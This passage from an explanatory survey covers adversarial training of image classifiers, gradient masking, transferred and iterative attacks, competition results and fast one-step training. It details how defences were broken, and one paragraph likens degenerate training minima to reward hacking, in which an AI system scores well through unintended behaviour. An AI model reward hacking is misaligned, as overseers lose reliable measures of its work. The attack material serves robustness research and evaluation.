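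| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

With a perturbation budget of ε = 8, the adversarially trained network classified about 74.5% of images correctly when the attacker took one step towards the least likely class, but only 3.0% when the attacker took ten smaller steps towards it. Adversarial training slightly lowered the network's accuracy against the basic iterative method at every budget.

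Kurakin and colleagues also tried replacing the network's ReLU units with several alternatives, including one whose output falls back towards zero when its input is large. With the strongest version of that unit, accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 4 rose from 8.0% to 25.8%. But the gain had almost disappeared by ε = 16, where accuracy was 2.4%, and accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on unaltered images and by 7 to 10 on one-step attacks. They suggest such units as an additional defence, but it would have been a weak one, since accuracy stayed so low at larger values of ε.

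Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also tried training on iterative attacks. They report that this took a lot of computation, gave no robustness, and significantly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. They give no figures, so the number of steps, the perturbation budget and the amount of computation are unclear. They guessed that resisting so large a class of inputs might require much larger models.

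### Model size

They found some evidence that larger networks do better with adversarial training. Adding two more blocks of layers to Inception v3 raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy at ε = 8 from 74.5% to 75.6%, and reduced the accuracy lost on unaltered images from 0.8 to 0.6 points. These improvements are small, and extra depth changes an architecture in several ways at once.

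For a cleaner test, they kept the number of layers the same and multiplied the number of filters in each convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the picture. Doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because each filter also has twice as many inputs. At each size, they trained one network with adversarial training and one without.

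Larger networks are more accurate even without an attack, so to compare robustness across sizes, Kurakin and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images. A ratio of 1 means the attack has no effect on accuracy. Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate size and lower for larger or smaller networks. With adversarial training, it kept rising with size, and for one-step attacks it came close to 1 when the network had twice the usual number of filters. Larger networks also tended to have higher ratios under iterative attacks, but none of those ratios came near 1.

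Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's Inception v3 model needed more than extra parameters to become robust. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list 21 adversarially trained ImageNet models and their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at ε = 4/255. The most robust is Swin-L, which has 196.5 million parameters and was trained on three-step PGD. It classifies 62.3% of images correctly under attack and 79.7% of unaltered ones. But a model with only 22.8 million parameters, slightly fewer than Inception v3, reaches 49.5% under attack.

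The 2016 network scored 7.5% at the same budget under a weaker attack. The newer models also differ from it in architecture and training recipe, so these figures can't isolate the effect of size. But they show that a network as small as Inception v3 can withstand iterative attacks at this budget, and that the "much larger models" guessed at in 2016 were not strictly necessary.

### How often the attacks transferred

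A black-box attacker has to build iterative attacks on a surrogate model. Kurakin and colleagues therefore measured how often each attack transfers between four normally trained networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting points, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4.

For each pair they altered 1,000 random test images using the source network. They kept those that the source had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and counted how many of these the target also got wrong. This corresponds to an attacker who checks each image on a surrogate and sends only the successful ones. They also recorded the target's error rate on all 1,000 images, for an attacker who doesn't check. The results for one Inception v3 as the source, at ε = 16, were:

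| | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network's error rate | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Successful images that also fooled the other Inception v3 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Successful images that also fooled Inception v4 | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| Other Inception v3's error rate on all altered images | 52% | 51% | 32% |

The attack that most often fooled the network it was built on (the source) was the least likely to fool other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, but did not investigate further. Attacks also transferred more often when ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, was larger. When ε went from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target network rose by more than 20%. A black-box attacker therefore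 has a reason to use the largest change that people will not notice.

The last row of the table is less reassuring about iterative attacks, because the basic iterative method caused almost exactly as much error on the second network as FGSM did. A smaller share of its successful images transferred, but it fooled the first network more often, which made up the difference. The iterative least-likely-class images had a smaller effect. An Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images, and these images added only about 10 points to that error.

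The gap between FGSM and the basic iterative method is much wider under top-5 scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five most probable labels. Under this scoring, 50% of successful FGSM images transferred between the two Inception v3 networks, compared with 15% for the basic iterative method and 8% for the iterative least-likely-class method. In many of the basic iterative method's transferred errors, the true label was apparently still among the top five.

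Kurakin and colleagues concluded from these measurements that their adversarially trained network had indirect protection against black-box attackers. The network resists one-step attacks, which are the kind that transfer well between models. Iterative attacks defeat it but transfer poorly, so an attacker who had to craft them on a surrogate model would struggle to use them.

The argument depends on the assumption that a network which resists one-step attacks computed from its own gradients also resists those computed from another network's gradients. The transfer experiments could not test this because every target was an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption the following year and found that it was false.

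## Why did resistance to one-step attacks not mean resistance to others?

Adversarial training should lower a network's loss on the worst change to the input that the attack budget allows. One-step training lowers the loss only at the input that a single gradient step produces, and that input depends on the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues realised that the training loss can therefore fall simply because the attack has become weaker.

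### Two solutions with the same training loss

Write x₁(θ) for the picture that a one-step attack makes from x, using the gradient of the network with parameters θ. One-step training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x_1(\theta),\,y)\big].$$

The parameters appear twice, once in the network that classifies the altered picture and once in the attack that makes it. If the network is flexible enough, two very different solutions bring this loss close to zero. In one, the network is robust, and no allowed change raises its loss much:

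$$L(\theta,x_1(\theta),y)\approx\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx 0 .$$

In the other, the loss is so sharply curved near each picture that the gradient there is a poor guide to what happens further away. The one-step attack lands on a harmless picture, while harmful ones remain within the budget:

$$L(\theta,x_1(\theta),y)\ll\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. The training loss does not favour the robust solution over it. They compare the outcome to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

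The degenerate minimum is a case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop pointing towards harmful changes even though such changes still exist. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that masking breaks the attacker's search but leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. Adversarial examples made on another network can therefore still work.

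### A worked example

Suppose the attacker controls a single number d, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$L(d)=5\max(0,\,d-0.2)+0.1\max(0,\,0.05-d).$$

The unaltered input is d = 0, where the loss is 0.005. The first term is zero until d passes 0.2, so the slope at 0 comes entirely from the second term and is −0.1. FGSM uses only the sign of the slope, so it moves d to −1, where the loss is 0.105. The loss is highest at the other end, d = 1, where it is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The attack reaches less than 3% of the maximum loss, and a developer who relied on it would think the model was safe.

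Smaller steps don't help here, because the slope stays at −0.1 all the way to the left. But suppose the attacker takes a half-step in a random direction before computing the slope. If the half-step goes right, to d = 0.5, the slope is +5 and the remaining half-step reaches d = 1. If it goes left, the attack ends at −1 as before. So half of all attempts find the worst point, still with one gradient computation each.

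Real images have far more directions than this, since an Inception v3 input contains about 268,000 numbers. An iterative attack that starts badly can usually change direction in later steps and still fool the network, which is why such attacks defeated the 2016 network.

### Evidence from the 2016 network

To check whether adversarial training had led Inception v3 to the degenerate minimum, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from a one-step least-likely-class attack with the loss from an iterative attack. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version. On Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%.

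The one-step and iterative attacks also pointed in less similar directions than before, with the average cosine similarity dropping from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was longer on the trained network (0.17) than on the ordinary one (0.10), which suggests that training had not made the real improvement of flattening the loss around each picture.

Error rates at ε = 16 show what this meant for an attacker:

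| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, from the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from other undefended networks | 42–44% | 35–36% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models than to a single-step white-box attack, which used the network's own parameters. Transferred attacks raised its error rate about 14 percentage points above the rate on unaltered images, three times the increase from the white-box attack. Kurakin and colleagues' argument for indirect black-box protection was flawed because training gave some protection from transferred attacks, but much less than one would infer from the white-box result.

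A network can score well against one-step attacks made with its own gradient either because it is robust or because its gradient is masked. To tell these apart, Tramèr and colleagues tested the same altered pictures on other networks. Inception v4, which has no defence, misclassified 39.2% of the pictures made on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradient was producing pictures that were easier for other networks to classify too.

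Label leaking doesn't explain these results, since the least-likely-class attack never uses the true label. Tramèr and colleagues also saw masking on MNIST, where they ruled out leaking by computing FGSM from the predicted label. In two of their MNIST architectures, the loss from the one-step attack fell to 0% of the loss from the iterative attack. The share was highest, at 16%, in a simple fully connected network that stayed close to linear, as one would expect if the degenerate solution depends on curvature.

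### A random step first

The attack in the table's fourth row is R+Step-LL, the targeted version of R+FGSM. R+FGSM first moves every pixel by α in a random direction and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'+(\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big),$$

where z is random noise. R+Step-LL replaces the second step with one towards the least likely label. Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε.

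On the adversarially trained Inception v3, R+Step-LL caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps. The main difference is that R+Step-LL takes its first step in a random direction instead of following the gradient. So at the original image, this network's gradient was less useful to the attacker than a random direction. The opposite happened on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused 41.6% error and R+Step-LL caused 37.5%.

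The random step also strengthened the attack on every undefended network tested, which suggests that ordinary networks are somewhat unsmooth near the data too. But the step made the attack transfer less well, so it mainly helps an attacker with white-box access.

When Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on R+FGSM instead, using MNIST, it reached more than 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18% against PGD with 20 steps. Randomising the attack, at least in this form, had not removed the shortcut.

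### Training on other networks' attacks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed Ensemble Adversarial Training so that the attacks would not depend only on the network being trained. The developer first collects a few already trained networks. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the network being trained or one of these others, and uses its gradients to alter half of the images.

The outside networks never change, so adjusting the trained network cannot weaken their attacks. If an outside network's attack produces d = 1 in the worked example, the loss there stays at 4 until the trained network learns to answer correctly at that point, however misleading the trained network's own slope at 0 is. The method can also take less computation than ordinary adversarial training, because the developer can compute the outside networks' gradients once in advance.

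To test it, they transferred 20 attacks from networks that had played no part in training, and recorded the highest error any of them caused at ε = 16:

| Network and training | Unaltered | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two outside networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three outside networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
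| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two outside networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Error under transferred attacks fell clearly for both architectures, while error on unaltered pictures rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third outside network made almost no difference. The higher error under the network's own one-step attack is partly a good sign, because that attack had recovered some of its strength. On the three ensemble-trained networks, it reached 13%, 18% and 14% of the iterative attack's loss. These networks had also trained on fewer pictures altered with their own gradients.

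Ensemble Adversarial Training did not improve white-box security. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of the 2016 network against R+Step-LL and the iterative least-likely-class attack. The outside networks supply a limited set of altered images during training, and a white-box attacker can search for others that none of those networks would have produced.

They also derived a guarantee from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models used on data that differs from their training data. It bounds the error under a future black-box attack, provided that the attack is not too different from those used in training. But a defender can't check that condition in advance, and new attacks soon tested it.

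### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017 Google Brain ran a competition for attacks and defences at NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence on 5,000 new pictures resembling ImageNet's. They drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 pictures. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

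Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 placed first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with 95.3% against the runner-up's 89.9%. They then published the model, which let later entrants compute its gradients. In the final round it came 56th of 107 with an average of 77.3%, and the most effective attack left it with 1.9%. Better attacks and access to the model may both have contributed to the fall.

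| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned denoiser (team TSAIL) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding (team iyswim) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Random changes to the picture (Rafael Moraes) | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Ensemble Adversarial Training alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average makes the defences look stronger than they were, because 65 of the 156 attacks aimed for a chosen label, and the organisers found such attacks much weaker. Ensemble Adversarial Training was still more useful as part of other defences than its own rank suggests. The entries in second and 24th place applied their random changes to the input before passing it to the published model. The winner placed denoisers in front of four networks, two of them trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks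 Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

The winning attack undermined the other half of the 2016 argument, that iterative attacks transfer poorly. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the attack, in which each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Images built this way on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the ordinary iterative method and 28.2% for FGSM. When the images were built on six networks at once and tested on a seventh, ensemble-trained one, between 23% and 40% succeeded, compared with 10% to 19% for the ordinary iterative method.

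Black-box protection has since improved. *RobustBlack* reports that the best transferred attacks succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the adversarially trained Swin-L, even when the attacker used a robust surrogate.

The competition's attackers could not design an attack for a particular defence because the defences were secret. With access to the winning denoiser's code, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, applied ordinary PGD to the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy dropped to 0% at ε = 4. The denoiser's developers had claimed white-box robustness, but they had tested it only against an attacker who knew about the classifier and not the denoiser.

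### Masked gradients in other defences

In the 2016 network, masking was an accident of training. Other developers built it into their defences, often without realising it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year, all of whose developers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

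Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow had co-developed, was meant to stop networks from behaving so linearly. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as normal but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 then fell from 50% to 0%.

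The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained the network only against their own weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist the new one.

Random resizing and padding, the competition's second-placed defence, changes the gradient each time the classifier runs, so a step that works for one random draw may fail for the next. Its developers had called an attack over all the possible draws computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of draws at each step, and reduced the accuracy of an Inception v3 with this defence from 32.8% to zero.

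A few defences use a long chain of computations meant to clean the image, which makes the gradient vanish or explode on the way back. Attackers could often break these defences too with an approximate gradient. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to remove perturbations, and its accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

### How to test for masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an evaluation has run into masked gradients:

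- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. More steps should make a white-box attack stronger, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture, so success should be 100%.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
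- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The 2016 network showed two of these under one-step attacks: transferred pictures caused more errors than white-box ones, and accuracy rose slightly as ε increased from 2 to 8.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack finds. In the worked example, obscurity to FGSM is 4 − 0.105 = 3.895. The true worst case is unknown for a real network, but the extra loss that a stronger attack finds is a lower bound on obscurity.

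Their stronger attack estimates which direction increases the loss without using the model's gradients. It changes the picture slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, compares the two losses, and repeats this many times. Because the two points lie a finite distance apart, the estimate can capture the broader slope of the loss despite small bumps. In the worked example, the losses at d = 0.5 and d = −0.5 are 1.5 and 0.055, so the comparison correctly shows that the loss increases to the right. At ε = 2 on ImageNet, the attack reduced the accuracy of the competition's winning denoiser from 75% to 0%, and that of the random resizing defence from 36% to under 1%.

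Passing the five checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected to this practice, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

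Masking still appears in new defences. "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) classifies several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the answers from several layers of the network. It seemed to reach 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced that to 11% using only known techniques. They replaced the unusual rule for combining answers with a plain average, attacked that version while averaging over the randomness, and used the resulting pictures against the real defence.

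They also checked the original evaluation with a newer test, in which the tester retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack on the retrained network. An attack that fails here is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original evaluation's attack succeeded in only 60% of cases.

Attacks can contain errors too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated their success because a bug allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. They now save the altered pictures and use a separate program to check them against the original defence.

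Some gradient masking comes from rounding alone. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers whose confidence was so high that their gradients were rounded to zero. Changing the attack's loss function made it work again.

Adversarial training on PGD was one of the two defences in the ICLR study that did not rely on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network below what its developers had claimed, and measured 47% at ε = 8. They noted that nobody had yet made this kind of training work well on ImageNet.

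## What made adversarial training work on large image models?

Adversarial training began to resist iterative attacks once developers trained on iterative attacks and had large enough networks to learn from them. Mądry and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by training the same wide ResNet in three ways, with a budget of ε = 8. (A ResNet is a deep network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input.)

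| Images used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, another case of label leaking, and it has no resistance to PGD. The PGD-trained network loses 8 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images but still classifies nearly half of the images correctly under PGD. On MNIST, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, PGD training gave 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under a 100-step PGD attack with 20 random starts.

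### Why training on PGD examples approximates the min-max problem

For each batch, the procedure runs seven PGD steps of size 2 and updates the parameters using only the resulting adversarial images. One random start per image is enough, because each image gets a new one the next time it is used in training.

This lowers the worst-case loss only if two things hold. PGD has to find a change close to the worst one, and Mądry and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 starting points suggests that it usually does as well as a gradient attack can. Then, reducing the loss at that one change has to reduce the maximum over all changes. For this they relied on Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Write the worst-case loss on one picture as

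$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

If L is smooth and a single change δ* attains the maximum, the theorem states that

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

A developer can therefore find the worst change to a picture, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the altered picture, without calculating how the worst change depends on the model's parameters.

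Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. First, ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient is undefined, though training should almost never land exactly on one. Second, PGD finds local maxima rather than the global one. The researchers argued that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update makes progress against that adversarial example. It may not make progress elsewhere in S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the search stops far below the maximum. Developers routinely stop the search early to save time.

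They missed another gap, which appears when several changes tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two changes to a picture, A and B, both give a loss of 1. The gradient with respect to the parameters is (2, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B. PGD finds A, so training moves the parameters by −0.1 × (2, 1). The loss at A falls by 0.5, but the loss at B rises by 0.3, so the worst-case loss goes from 1 to 1.3. A smaller step would still raise the worst-case loss, but by less. Lowering just the second parameter would have reduced both losses.

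*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' corollary of the theorem, showing that a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Exact ties between worst-case examples may be rare, but Mądry and colleagues had found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses. Latorre and colleagues' corrected method gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests mostly on experiments, in which the loss on PGD examples falls steadily and the resulting networks withstand other gradient attacks.

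### The need for larger networks

A robust classifier has to separate the whole boxes of allowed changes around the training pictures, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the pictures alone. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD examples ended up giving every digit the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

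On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a PGD-trained ResNet ten times wider raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. At this scale, extra capacity mainly reduced how much accuracy on unaltered images the network lost through adversarial training.

The MNIST result was possible partly because the pictures are simple. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each did little more than set pixels below some threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. Digits stay legible because nearly all their pixels are black or white, but photographs would lose much of their content. When these features were copied into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

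### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) were the first to report PGD training on ImageNet, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained Inception v3 on a mix of unaltered and altered pictures, as in 2016, for about six days on 53 GPUs. At ε = 16, the network classified 3.9% of pictures correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network.

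They then added a term to the loss. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that a picture and its altered version have the same label, but not that they are more alike than two different pictures of dogs. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between their logits:

$$\text{Loss}=J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x'_i)\big\|^2,$$

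where J is the usual adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, x′ᵢ is the altered version of xᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reported accuracy rose to 27.9%.

The attacks behind that figure took at most ten steps. For *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) downloaded the published model and found that accuracy fell sharply when they raised the number of steps from the default 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of pictures correctly and returned the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Their plots showed that the loss around some pictures was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their own figures came from different models, which they had not released.

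In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used PGD training to make ImageNet models that withstood long attacks. They trained only on adversarial images, each made with 30 PGD steps at ε = 16. Training a 152-layer ResNet took 52 hours on 128 GPUs. Its accuracy was 52.5% under a 10-step PGD attack and 39.2% under a 2,000-step attack, with little drop between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

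They had also noticed that a perturbation too small to see in the picture produces strong activity in irrelevant regions of the network's intermediate layers. To suppress this activity, they inserted blocks that compute a weighted average of values from similar locations and add it back to the original value at each location. Four such blocks raised accuracy against a 2,000-step attack to 42.6%. The attacker could compute gradients through the blocks, unlike the attacker in the original evaluation of the denoiser that won the 2017 competition. A system built on this design won the 2018 competition with 50.6%, ahead of the runner-up's 40.8%. A defence scored on a picture only if it withstood all 48 attacks.

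The denoising blocks get the title, but they contributed 3.4 points, and the plain network had already reached 39.2%. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, looked for what had made the difference. They kept the network and the attack fixed and varied the other ingredients:

| ImageNet network and training | Steps in the test attack | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
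|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, altered and unaltered pictures (Kannan and colleagues) | up to 10 | 3.9% |
| Logit pairing, published model (Engstrom and colleagues) | up to 1,000 | 0.6% |
| ResNet-152, altered and unaltered pictures | 2,000 | 20.9% |
| The same with logit pairing | 2,000 | 23.0% |
| The same without logit pairing, separate normalisation | 2,000 | 38.3% |
| ResNet-152, altered pictures only | 2,000 | 39.2% |
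| The same with denoising blocks (Xie and colleagues) | 2,000 | 42.6% |

Removing the unaltered pictures from training nearly doubled robust accuracy. Xie and Yuille traced the effect to batch normalisation. Unaltered and adversarial pictures produce clearly different means and spreads, so one set of statistics fits neither. When they gave each kind separate batches and statistics, training on both reduced robust accuracy by less than a point.

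Kurakin and colleagues had advised the opposite in 2016, recommending that altered and unaltered pictures share a batch. Separate statistics still do not make a network accurate and robust at the same time. The network reaches 79.3% accuracy with the statistics for unaltered pictures and is robust with the other set, but at test time nobody knows whether a picture has been altered, so nobody knows which set to use.

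Mixing cannot fully explain the earlier failures, because Xie and Yuille's mixed network still did far better than Kannan and colleagues' 3.9%. Xie and Yuille used a different, deeper network and trained it with more attack steps. Depth itself seems to matter, since they report that robustness kept improving substantially up to 638 layers, whereas ordinary accuracy hardly improves beyond 152.

All the accuracies in the table come from attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, usually one picked at random. Engstrom and colleagues point out that these are easier to resist than attacks that accept any error. Adversarial training also made models less accurate on unaltered pictures. Xie and colleagues' plain ResNet-152 classified 62.3% of them correctly after adversarial training, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

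### One-step training returns

Thirty attack steps make training about thirty times as costly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single step. They start each perturbation at a random point, drawing every pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε, take one FGSM step of size α, and clip the result to the budget. They tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps of PGD from 10 starts:

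| Training at ε = 8/255 | Unaltered | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

"Fast Is Better Than Free" describes one-step training as just as effective as PGD training, but its own table shows PGD training nearly 5 points ahead in robust accuracy when both use the same accelerated setup. Most of the time saved came from general techniques, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. These brought PGD training down to 69 minutes, compared with about 83 hours for Mądry and colleagues' original version, which used a different network. Using a single step cut the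 time by a further factor of about six.

With shorter training, the one-step method reached 45% in six minutes. On ImageNet it reached 43% in 12 hours, while the fastest earlier method took 50 hours. The ImageNet result used a perturbation limit of ε = 2/255, an eighth of the limit that Xie and colleagues had used.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried adding a random step before FGSM, a method called R+FGSM, but their network failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues attribute the failure to R+FGSM's more restricted start and step size. Its random step and gradient step each move every pixel by ε/2, so each pixel's total change is −ε, 0 or +ε, and about half of the pixels return to their original values. Wong and colleagues use a gradient step of α = 1.25ε, which is larger than any random starting offset, so every pixel ends up at least ε/4 from its original value in the direction the gradient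 indicates.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it in a run of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. For about 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the network became more robust, and its loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times its loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

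In their experiments, a random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. Stopping training before the collapse preserves some robustness, but at 16/255 it left robust accuracy at 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for PGD training with ten steps.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM always moves every pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to move every pixel by the full ε too. Training on these perturbations gave 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not essential.

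Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. In a picture with d pixel values, an FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of ε√d. After a random start, part of the gradient step merely cancels the random change, and the average squared length becomes

$$d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

At α = 1.25ε this gives a length of about 0.89ε√d. FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so if length is what matters, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should work just as well. With early stopping and a budget of 8/255, a step of 7/255 without randomness gave 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step.

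Length cannot explain every case. R+FGSM's perturbations are shorter still, at roughly 0.71ε√d, and training on them failed on MNIST.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss is by taking the cosine similarity between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget, averaged over pictures. This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It collapsed at the same time as robustness. Their method, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low alignment, so the network can no longer lower its loss by making the loss surface curve around each picture. FGSM training with GradAlign avoided the collapse at larger budgets too and came close to the robustness of ten-step PGD training.

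### Newer accounts of the collapse

Work from 2026 adds detail on what happens to the weights, the perturbations and the loss surface.

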